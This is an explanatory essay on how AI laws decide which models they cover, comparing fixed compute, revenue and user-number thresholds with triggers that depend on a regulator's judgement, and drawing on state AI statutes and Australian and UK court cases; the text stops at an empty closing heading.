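# Regulatory triggers for AI obligations: a regulator's judgement versus objective thresholds

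## What a regulatory trigger is

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law that must hold before a duty applies to someone, or before an official may use a power. Laws on artificial intelligence need triggers because legislators mean the heaviest duties for a few powerful models and not for every spam filter. A drafter can pick those models out by a fact that anyone could check, by an official's opinion of them, or by a mixture. Here are three invented clauses that put the same duty on a developer:

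> **Clause A.** A developer must commission an independent safety test of a model before releasing it if the developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
>
> **Clause B.** A developer must commission an independent safety test of a model before releasing it if the regulator is satisfied that the model poses a serious risk to public safety.
>
> **Clause C.** A developer must commission an independent safety test of a covered model before releasing it. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is covered unless the developer proves that it poses no serious risk to public safety. The regulator may designate any other model it considers equally dangerous.

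Clause A is an *objective threshold*. The duty applies to any model above the number, whatever the regulator thinks of it. Clause B is a *judgement trigger*, where the duty depends on the regulator holding a stated opinion. Clause C mixes the two. A model above the number counts as covered until its developer proves otherwise, which is called a *rebuttable presumption*. The regulator can also reach models below the number by *designation*, a decision that names a particular model or company. Several AI laws already use numbers like the one in Clause A, and the EU's AI Act has a scheme like Clause C.

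The operations in Clause A are the arithmetic steps that computers carry out while a developer trains a model. Their total is the model's *training compute*, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor rescinded, required developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, gives two reasons for using training compute as a measure. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. When the paper appeared, the most capable models had used at most half the order's threshold, so the threshold applied only to the next generation of models.

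That leading edge is roughly what people mean by a *frontier model*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and compute to build and can then power many applications. The models that qualify as frontier change over time. The report's examples, from March 2025, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which later models have since overtaken. A fixed number in a statute doesn't adjust as models improve, so it will pick out the same systems as "frontier model" only for a while. Drafters have mostly defined their own terms, such as "dual-use foundation model" in the executive order.

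In this field, a trigger is "objective" if it depends on a fact rather than on an official's opinion of that fact. It need not be numerical or precise. An article on Mondaq about an Australian refugee case gives the example of a law under which an officer may close a road if the road is dangerous. People can disagree about whether a road is dangerous, but the power depends on the danger, so an officer who closes a safe road in good faith had no power to do it. Adding the words "if the officer thinks" would make the power depend on the officer's opinion. Similarly, deleting "the regulator is satisfied that" from Clause B would make it an objective trigger, though no easier to apply.

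The executive order had a broad definition of this kind alongside its numerical threshold, covering models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* classes that definition as resting on subjective evaluations, which fairly describes the work involved. But the definition did not say whose opinion would settle whether a model qualified, which a court will usually want to know first.

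### The four elements of a trigger

Every trigger consists of a condition, someone who decides whether the model meets it, a degree of certainty that person must reach, and a consequence.

| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | More than 10²⁶ operations | The regulator's satisfaction that the model poses a serious risk | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a designation |
| Who decides | The developer at first, a court in the end | The regulator | The developer counts; the regulator designates |
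| How sure | The count is above the line or it is not | "Satisfied" | Above the line, the developer must prove safety; below it, the regulator must "consider" the model dangerous |
| What follows | The duty applies at once | The duty applies once the regulator is satisfied | The duty applies above the line; below it, the regulator chooses |

Under Clause A, the developer makes the first call by adding up its own compute. The duty applies once the total crosses the threshold, even if the developer miscalculates and no official acts. Relying on the company's own assessment is an obvious weakness. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that widespread "null compliance" can follow when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them. A test that looks purely numerical can also depend on the developer's judgement. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill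 that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

How sure the decider must be depends on two parts of a law's wording. The first is the verb for the decider's state of mind. A law may let a regulator act when it suspects something, when it has *reasonable grounds* to believe it (facts that would lead a reasonable person to that belief), or when it is satisfied of it. The second is what the regulator must suspect, believe or be satisfied of. For example, section 116 of Australia's Migration Act lets a minister cancel a visa if satisfied that the holder's presence "is or may be, or would or might be, a risk" to the health, safety or good order of the community. Before a 2014 amendment, the words were "is, or would be, a risk". The tennis player Novak Djokovic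 challenged a cancellation that rested on this section. In *Djokovic v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia read the added words as lowering the threshold, so that the minister still had to be satisfied, but only of a possible risk.

Changing "poses" to "may pose" in Clause B would have the same effect on AI developers, and probably a large one. Hardly anyone could rule out that a new and very capable model poses a serious risk, so a regulator could be satisfied that almost every frontier model may pose one.

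The consequence is usually expressed with "must" or "may". The *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual*, which follows George Coode's older analysis of legal sentences, teaches drafters to use these verbs to set how a provision affects people. All three clauses use "must" to impose a duty on the developer, and Clause C also uses "may" to give the regulator a power.

### Discretion, rule-making and penalties

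That "may" gives the regulator a discretion, but only once the trigger is met. The power that the minister used against Djokovic required him to be satisfied that a ground for cancellation existed and that cancellation would be in the public interest. Even then, the wording was that he "may cancel" the visa, so he could still have left it in place. The Federal Court of Australia treated the minister's satisfaction as a precondition and the choice whether to act as a further decision that must itself be reasonable. Similarly, the regulator in Clause C might consider a small model dangerous but decide not to designate it, perhaps because the developer has already agreed to a test.

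Clause B gives the regulator no such choice once it is satisfied, but it does not require the regulator to examine any model. Until the regulator examines a model and forms a view, no duty applies, even if the model is very dangerous. Clause A does not have this gap, because the duty exists even if the regulator does nothing. A drafter who prefers Clause B can narrow the gap by requiring the regulator to assess each new model within a fixed time.

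A power to write general rules is different from a power to apply them to a particular developer. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) distinguishes the rules by which US agencies bind the public from their decisions in individual cases and from their enforcement actions. Suppose that a regulator may raise the number in Clause A from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Choosing the new figure takes a good deal of judgement, but the regulator uses that judgement once, for everybody. Clause A is still an objective threshold, because a developer still only has to count. Executive Order 14110 followed this pattern, with 10²⁶ as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, though only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.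 Saying that a law "gives the regulator discretion" therefore tells a reader little, because the discretion may lie in setting the threshold or in deciding who has crossed it, and the two put a developer in very different positions.

Penalties come later still, because they require a breach. A developer whose model meets the condition in Clause B breaks a rule only by releasing the model untested, not by building it. An official finding of "serious risk to public safety" is therefore closer to a notice that the rules now apply than to a verdict, although the wording obscures this. To fine the developer, a regulator also has to establish that the developer released the model without testing it.

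### Judicial review and deference

A developer who disputes the regulator's decision will often seek *judicial review*, in which a judge examines whether an official decision was lawful. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a public guide for England and Wales, describes this as a challenge to how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the conclusion was right. The judge will not substitute the court's own decision. A developer can therefore win and gain little, because the public body may lawfully make the same decision again. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts check whether the agency had statutory authority, whether its decision was reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the required procedure.

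*Deference* is the weight a court gives to the official's view. Paul Daly's *A Theory of Deference in Administrative Law* argues that the word covers two practices. In epistemic deference, the court answers the question itself but gives weight to the official's view, as it might to an expert's. In doctrinal deference, the law gives the decision to the official, and the court must accept it as long as it stays within limits such as reasonableness.

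He illustrates this with *Morse v. Frederick*, a US Supreme Court case about a student whose school suspended him for unfurling a banner that read "Bong Hits 4 Jesus". Chief Justice Roberts held that a principal may punish speech that can reasonably be viewed as promoting illegal drug use, which gave the decision to the principal. Roberts then gave weight to this principal's own reading of the banner's puzzling text.

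Clause B leaves the question of serious risk to the regulator, so it invites doctrinal deference. Clause A leaves no question to the regulator, but a judge with two rival estimates of a training run might still favour the one from the regulator's engineers, which would be epistemic deference. The High Court of Australia's *Corporation of the City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission*, a planning case about an objective condition, raised the question of how much weight the authority's opinion should carry.

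### What turns on the choice

Every trigger will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and the choice of trigger determines who bears the consequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that training compute is a stand-in for capability, which is in turn a stand-in for risk. Clause A relies on training compute, so its errors are set when the legislature picks the number. The developer of a harmless model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must pay for a test and cannot argue for an exemption, while the public bears the risk from a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which needs no test. More dangerous models will fall below the threshold as better algorithms get more capability out of less compute.

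Under Clause B, the regulator judges each model separately and can err in either direction. If it raises a false alarm, the developer bears the consequences unless it can persuade a court that the decision was unlawful, which takes more than showing that it was mistaken. If the regulator misses a real risk, the public is exposed to it. Clause C gives the developer the burden of proof in doubtful cases above the threshold. Proving a negative about a general-purpose system is hard, so a drafter who wants developers to have a real chance of meeting that burden would need to say what proof is enough.

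The clauses differ more sharply in timing. Bommasani and colleagues use *determination time* to mean the moment at which somebody can first measure the quantity that matters. A developer may estimate training compute before training begins, if only for its own budget. It can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and it learns the model's effect on the public only after release. Under Clause B, the developer must also wait for the regulator's decision. This limits which duties a drafter can sensibly attach. A duty to screen training data is useless if the developer learns only after training that the duty applies to it. A judgement trigger can just about work for a pre-release test, the duty in the three clauses, provided the regulator decides quickly. Vagueness about scope also does harm, because cautious companies do more than the law requires, others do less and are punished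 for it, and the public pays for the litigation.

The clauses also differ in what a court can check. Lawyers call anything that must exist before an official has power a *jurisdictional fact*. Some reserve the term for objective facts, but the Federal Court of Australia also applies it to states of mind. *The importance of jurisdictional facts for decision-makers*, a note on Australian law by the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that a court can decide an objective fact afresh and hear evidence that the official never saw. Where the law requires only the official's belief, courts are reluctant to interfere without a glaring error. A developer disputing Clause A could bring its computing logs to court and win by showing that it had not met the threshold.

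A dispute over an Australian drilling plan shows how a judgement trigger limits what a party can challenge. As AUSPUBLAW's *Reasonable satisfaction of consultation* recounts, Mr Tipakalippa argued that the energy company Santos had never consulted the traditional owners of the Tiwi Islands. The judge rejected that argument because approval of the plan depended on whether the regulator was reasonably satisfied about consultation, not on whether consultation had taken place. Mr Tipakalippa still won, because the regulator had too little information to be lawfully satisfied, which made its approval invalid. A developer caught by Clause B would likewise have to challenge the regulator's information and reasoning. The developer's own proof that its model is safe might count for little if the regulator had never received it.

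## Objective thresholds based on compute, revenue and user numbers

Three American states now have laws with a trigger like Clause A. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws impose basic duties on a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and stricter duties if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

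### What the three laws count

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any computation the developer adds later, mainly through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score). A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, though neither stage would do so alone.

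Anyone who trains such a model is a *frontier developer*. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must then publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, in addition to meeting the duties of every frontier developer.

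The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has almost the same definitions as California's law. In the version that the governor signed in December 2025, according to JD Supra, a "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. That version also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definitions do not mention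 distillation. A laboratory that has spent $600 million on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original act, but has only the basic duties under the amended one.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies both thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

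| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Same | Same |
| Test for stricter duties | More than $500 million revenue, with affiliates, in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Does an intention to use that much compute count? | Yes | Yes | Not in the wording |
| Additions to California's duties for large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year; yearly audit from 2028 |
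| Exemption for academic research | None in the definitions | Accredited colleges and universities in the state | None in the definitions |

A developer can usually tell in advance whether it will meet the compute test. In California and New York, a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations is already a frontier developer, so a company can tell from its own plans. The Illinois wording is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, but a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this means nobody qualifies until the total passes that threshold, though the more sensible reading is that starting a run that will pass it is enough. The difference matters little for now, because the basic duties mostly begin with a release or an incident.

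Under a revenue threshold, a company's status can change only once a year and always a little late. A developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 keeps the lighter duties until the end of 2027, however capable its models are by then. Under SB 315, the first audit duty starts no earlier than 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large.

California's legislature evidently cared about predictability. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. When it does, it must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

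### Estimating training compute

For the kind of model that these laws are about, engineers use a simple approximation:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Predicting one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

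Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

> 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the American threshold, though well above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of the largest closed models seldom publish either input, so an example above the line has to be invented. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

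> 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the line.

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

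Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model writes long attempts at each task before it learns from them. The three laws include computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers those attempts. They have no rule on whether to count abandoned training runs, or the compute that an older model used to write training text for a newer one. For a developer close to the threshold, counting this compute could decide whether the law applies.

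Outsiders who know roughly what hardware a data centre contains can also estimate a training run's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of the run. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer would therefore struggle to hide a run at ten times the threshold, but the method is too rough to establish whether a run at 1.1 times the threshold has crossed it.

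### From compute to capability to risk

California's legislators wrote SB 53 to address "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the law does not use this definition to decide which models it covers. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and inferring a catastrophic risk from that threshold takes two steps, either of which can fail.

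The first step is to infer capability from compute. If two developers use similar methods in the same year, the one that trains with ten times more compute will normally get the more capable model. The inference is weaker when their methods differ. A distilled model has much of a larger model's ability but takes far less compute to train, and a model trained only on biological data may do one dangerous thing well even with very little training compute.

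The second step is from capability to risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one developer screens its users and blocks dangerous requests while the other publishes its model's *weights* (the trained parameters) for anyone to download and modify.

These errors add up. Suppose ten models are above the line, nine of them have a worrying capability, and three of those nine still pose a serious risk after their developers have added safeguards. The law then puts duties on the developers of all ten models in order to reach three. This is acceptable if the duty is to publish a document, but much less so if it is to delay a release for six months. The example also leaves out dangerous models below the line, about which the law collects no information. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may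 one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Any published number also gives developers a reason to plan their work so as to stay below it.

### How far a fixed number drifts

Better algorithms would gradually make a threshold of 10²⁶ too high, even if it were right when a legislature chose it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year, which is a halving every six months.

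If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after three years a developer needs only 10²⁶ ÷ *g*³ operations to build a model that once took 10²⁶.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute then needed to match a 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
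| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 6.8 × 10²³ |

On the central estimate, a model trained three years later could be as capable as those the law was written for while using less than a twentieth of the threshold compute.

These figures are less certain than they look in the table. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from how well they help with a cyberattack. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that the gains depend heavily on scale. Most of the improvement they could account for came from a change in model design that helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If they are right, developers with little compute have gained less than the average suggests, and the last rows of the table are probably too alarming.

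A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad as training runs grow. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing by four to five times a year, or between 64 and 125 times over three years. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁶ operations will go from exceptional to ordinary, and many developers far from the frontier will cross the threshold.

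Whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise with their spending, while one meant to cover every model above some level of danger has to fall as methods improve. SB 53 contains both aims, so moving its threshold in either direction will fail one of them. The Department of Technology must keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier, which implies raising the threshold, but the finding about smaller companies implies lowering it.

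### Compute spent when a model runs

The three laws count the compute used in training but not in *inference*, which happens each time someone uses the finished model. This omission matters more now that models can work through a problem at length before answering, or try it many times and choose the best attempt, which often improves their results. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, 2023) estimates that on some tasks a developer could make up for about ten times less training compute by using ten to a hundred times more compute when the model runs. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might then match one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ on those tasks, but only the second would count as a frontier model.

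Adding inference compute to the total would not fix the test, because the total would then measure how popular a model is. The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example uses about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token it processes or generates. If its customers send and receive 10 trillion tokens a day, it uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day and reaches 10²⁶ in five days. Counting the compute used for a single answer would be a better test, but users often decide how long the model runs, so the developer could not know before release whether the law applied. Training compute is at least fixed by the time a developer has to comply.

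### The dispute over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concede most of these weaknesses in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They argue that training compute has a combination of advantages that no other measure offers: it tracks capability, is predictable before training, costs almost nothing to measure, and can be checked by outsiders. They do not claim that it measures risk. They propose using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then using other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs.

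Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that small models were regularly beating far larger ones, and that governments had not justified the particular numbers they chose. If governments must use thresholds, she argued, they should adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures.

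Hooker is right about the second inference, from compute to risk, and Heim and Koessler hardly dispute the point. They disagree with Hooker about whether a poor filter is better than the alternatives when a filter is needed. Before training, the choice is between compute, some other fact about the project such as its budget, and a guess. This is a good argument for attaching light duties to compute, but a weak one for attaching heavy duties, and it does not help with dangerous models that never reach the threshold. The three state laws attach fairly modest duties to compute alone. Crossing 10²⁶ leads mainly to publishing and reporting, and the more expensive duties apply only to developers that also have $500 million in revenue.

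### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose making the developer the main object of regulation. A characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, would trigger duties that govern the company's conduct.

Proponents of thresholds based on a company's spending rest their case partly on the problems with compute thresholds, which they expect to get worse as more capability comes from reinforcement learning and inference. They also argue that some of the most serious risks are not tied to any particular model. Thieves may steal a company's weights or research secrets. A company may use a powerful system internally for months without releasing it, or use its models to speed up its own research. Rules triggered by a single model are poorly suited to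 these risks, because the same security team and managers are responsible for every model the company has. A spending threshold also exempts a university or start-up that trains one large model and does nothing else on that scale.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous, just as a compute threshold might. DeepSeek's success with comparatively little compute made this risk more than theoretical. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best if dangerous capabilities appear first at the biggest spenders, which gives governments some warning before developers that spend less catch up. That seems likely for now, but the drift calculation suggests that the warning may last only a few years.

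Spending tests also need accounting rules. A legislature would have to define what counts as AI research in a company that also sells phones or advertising, and decide which companies in a group to count together. The state laws include affiliates' revenue, so a wealthy parent company cannot keep its laboratory in the lighter tier by giving it separate accounts.

These laws already go some way towards entity-based regulation, since revenue is a fact about the company. But revenue is an odd choice, because a laboratory can be at the frontier for years before it sells much. New York's original test, $100 million of spending on compute for frontier models, was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind than its replacement.

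### A user-number test and Wikipedia

Counting users is more common in internet regulation, where a British example shows how an objective test can catch a body that hardly anyone had in mind. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services. A minister defines the category in regulations, after advice from the communications regulator Ofcom, and the aim was to reach large platforms where a post can go viral. Under the regulations of February 2025, a service belongs in Category 1 if it meets either of these conditions:

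- It has more than 34 million monthly UK users and uses a content recommender system.
- It has more than 7 million monthly UK users, uses a content recommender system, and lets users forward or share each other's content.

About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. Most of them look up what they want and leave, and very little on the site goes viral. But the regulations define a recommender system as almost any algorithm that affects how users may encounter other users' content. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed helps volunteer moderators check new articles by sorting them and predicting their quality. Few readers have ever seen the tool, but it might be enough to put Wikipedia in Category 1.

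The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, took the government to court. It was particularly worried about a duty to let users filter out content from people who have not verified their identity. Wikipedia articles are written jointly. The first sentence of one about Queen Elizabeth II has eleven authors, and it would make little sense with half of their contributions removed. The foundation said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its UK readers to avoid being placed in Category 1.

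The evidence in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025), the High Court judgment on the claim, shows that this was not simply an oversight. Officials had not expected Wikipedia to qualify, but they told the minister that it might. They considered exempting charities, services without paid advertising, and recommender systems that are not integral to a service. They advised against all of these because, without more research, an exemption might exclude platforms that the minister wanted to cover. Ofcom believed that it had no power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. A junior minister agreed "reluctantly" to go ahead.

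The court could strike down the regulation only if the minister had made it unlawfully. The foundation first argued that the minister had not considered, as the act required, how recommender systems affect the spread of content. Johnson accepted that the minister had not thought about every way such a system might work, and that the New Pages Feed might well be one that makes nothing go viral. But he held that the act did not require such a detailed analysis, and that it was enough for the minister to have considered Ofcom's general advice. The foundation also argued that the decision was irrational, breached human rights and wrongly treated Wikipedia like a social media company. MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that all four arguments failed.

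An objective threshold can leave a regulator with much to interpret. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia met the test, and neither side asked the judge to decide. The user count was uncertain because Wikipedia's readers need not log in, one person may use several devices, and some visitors are bots. It was also legally unclear whether moderators are "users". If they are not, a tool that only moderators can use falls outside the test.

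Although the foundation lost, Johnson said that a public decision with a significant impact on Wikipedia's ability to operate would probably be unlawful unless the government could justify it. Ofcom must interpret the regulation compatibly with human rights as far as it can. If that is not enough, the minister can amend the regulation and arguably would have to. According to CADE's *Wikimedia Foundation loses initial legal challenge over UK Online Safety Act*, the ruling left room for another challenge if Ofcom puts Wikipedia in Category 1.

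Much of that protection exists because a minister set the threshold in a regulation, which a court can review and the minister can change. In the American state laws, the legislatures wrote the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into the statutes. A non-profit laboratory in California that exceeded it could dispute the calculation or argue that its system was not a foundation model. To challenge the threshold itself, the laboratory would have to persuade a court that the statute was unconstitutional or otherwise overridden by higher law.

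## How courts tell a judgement trigger from an objective one

If a developer disputes an objective trigger in court, the judge decides whether the triggering fact exists. The judge's role is narrower when the trigger is a regulator's state of mind, because the only questions are whether the regulator had that state of mind and reached it lawfully.

*Enfield*, the Australian planning case, was about an objective fact. A company called Collex wanted to treat more kinds of liquid waste at its plant. State law barred the planning commission from approving a "special industry" unless the minister and the local council agreed. Special industries included those likely to produce smells that neighbours would find offensive. The commission classed the plant as general industry and approved it without the council's agreement. The council sued. The trial judge heard three expert witnesses, found that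 the plant would smell offensive several times a year, and held that it was a special industry. An appeal court thought he should have accepted the commission's classification unless it was obviously wrong. The High Court of Australia disagreed, because the commission's power depended on whether the plant was a special industry. The judge therefore had to decide that for himself on the evidence in front of him. The High Court warned that if courts deferred on such facts, officials might be tempted to shape their findings to give themselves power.

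A minister revoked Victor Makarov's Australian citizenship because of his convictions for child sex offences. The law barred revocation if the minister was satisfied that it would leave the person stateless, and Makarov wanted to call an expert to show that it would. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Makarov v Minister for Home Affairs (No 2)* (2020), Justice Katzmann ruled that evidence inadmissible because the bar depended on the minister's satisfaction, not on whether Makarov would in fact be stateless. Makarov could still make the much narrower argument that the minister had reached his view unlawfully.

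Under an objective trigger, a court's willingness to hear new evidence helps the regulator as well as developers. The regulator can test the model again later, and those tests may reveal abilities that the regulator only suspected when it acted.

Makarov's case also shows that making a legal test depend on an official's satisfaction can weaken a protection as well as widen a power. If a law exempts a model when "the regulator is satisfied that it is safe", even a safe model has no exemption until the regulator is satisfied.

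### The usual wording

Drafters use a few stock phrases for triggers. The table applies six of them to the same condition, a serious risk from a model, ordered from the one a court can check most fully to the one it can check least.

| Wording | What must exist | What a court can check |
|---|---|---|
| "if the model poses a serious risk" | The risk | Whether the model poses that risk |
| "if the regulator has reasonable grounds to believe" that it does | Facts that support the belief | Whether those facts would lead a reasonable person to believe it |
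| "if the regulator is reasonably satisfied" that it does | Satisfaction, reasonably reached | Whether the regulator could reasonably be satisfied on the material it had |
| "if the regulator is satisfied" that it does | Satisfaction | Whether the regulator reached its view lawfully |
| "if, in the regulator's opinion," it does | An opinion | Much the same |
| "if the regulator considers it appropriate" | A view about what to do | Whether the regulator used its power lawfully |

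The biggest change is between the first two rows, where the dispute stops being about the model and becomes about the regulator. Under "reasonable grounds", a court can still examine something outside the regulator's mind, but the regulator's belief need not be true. For example, a careful laboratory's report that a model can help design a pathogen might give a regulator reasonable grounds to believe it, even if the laboratory later finds a mistake in its tests. But in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime British case, the court held that "reasonable cause to believe" required only that the minister thought he had reasonable cause.

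In Australia, requiring a regulator to be "reasonably satisfied" probably adds little to requiring it to be "satisfied". The High Court of Australia said in *Enfield* that if the planning law had depended on whether the commission was satisfied, courts would have required the commission to form its view reasonably on the material it had. Drafters may still want to include "reasonably" to prevent an argument about whether the requirement is there.

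The difference between "satisfied" and "in its opinion" is even smaller, and Australian judges have tended to treat the two phrases alike. In ordinary English, though, "satisfied" suggests that somebody had to persuade the regulator, while an opinion may be little more than an impression.

"Considers appropriate" is different because it doesn't specify any fact. The planning law in *Enfield* similarly let the commission attach whatever conditions it "thinks fit" to an approval. A developer can't contest such a trigger by arguing that its model is harmless, unless another part of the law makes harm relevant. The developer would have to show that the regulator misused the power, for instance by pursuing a purpose unrelated to the law.

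### Age, need and the Children Act

One sentence of a statute can contain several kinds of trigger. Under section 20 of England's Children Act 1989, a local authority must house "any child in need within their area who appears to them to require accommodation". An asylum seeker from Afghanistan, known as A, said he was 15. Two social workers in Croydon assessed him as an adult. His lawyers then produced a birth certificate and a report from a paediatrician who put his age between 15 and 17. The lower courts held that the authority's assessment should stand unless the authority had acted unfairly or irrationally.

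The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009) and held that a court must decide whether a person is a child. Lady Hale pointed out that the act defines a child as a person under eighteen, not someone the authority thinks is under eighteen. An earlier version of the law referred to a child "appearing to them" to be under seventeen, and courts presume that drafters drop such words on purpose. The same definition governs a power to lock up a child for up to 72 hours without a court's permission. An adult locked up by mistake could go to court, and the judge would have to find out how old he was.

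It was for the authority to decide whether a child was "in need", although the act does not mention its opinion there, because the decision requires judging what standard of health or development is reasonable for the particular child, how likely the child is to reach it, and which services might help. The test for accommodation is expressly whether the child appears to the authority to require it.

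A question can have an objective answer even when that answer is hard to find. Nobody could be certain of A's age, and another judge had found that paediatricians were no more reliable than experienced social workers at estimating it, but he was either under eighteen or he was not. Engineers' estimates of a secretive developer's training compute may likewise differ by a factor of three, but the developer used a definite amount, so a court could properly settle the dispute.

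A court must also decide which part of a provision the regulator's belief covers. The Children Act lets a police officer remove a child to safety on "reasonable cause to believe" that the child would otherwise suffer significant harm. Lady Hale read the belief as covering the harm, but not whether the person is a child. Suppose a regulator may act if it has "reasonable grounds to believe that a frontier model poses a serious risk". By the same reasoning, a developer could ask a court to decide for itself whether its system is a frontier model, but could challenge only the regulator's grounds for believing that the system poses a serious risk.

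### A declaration about Malaysia

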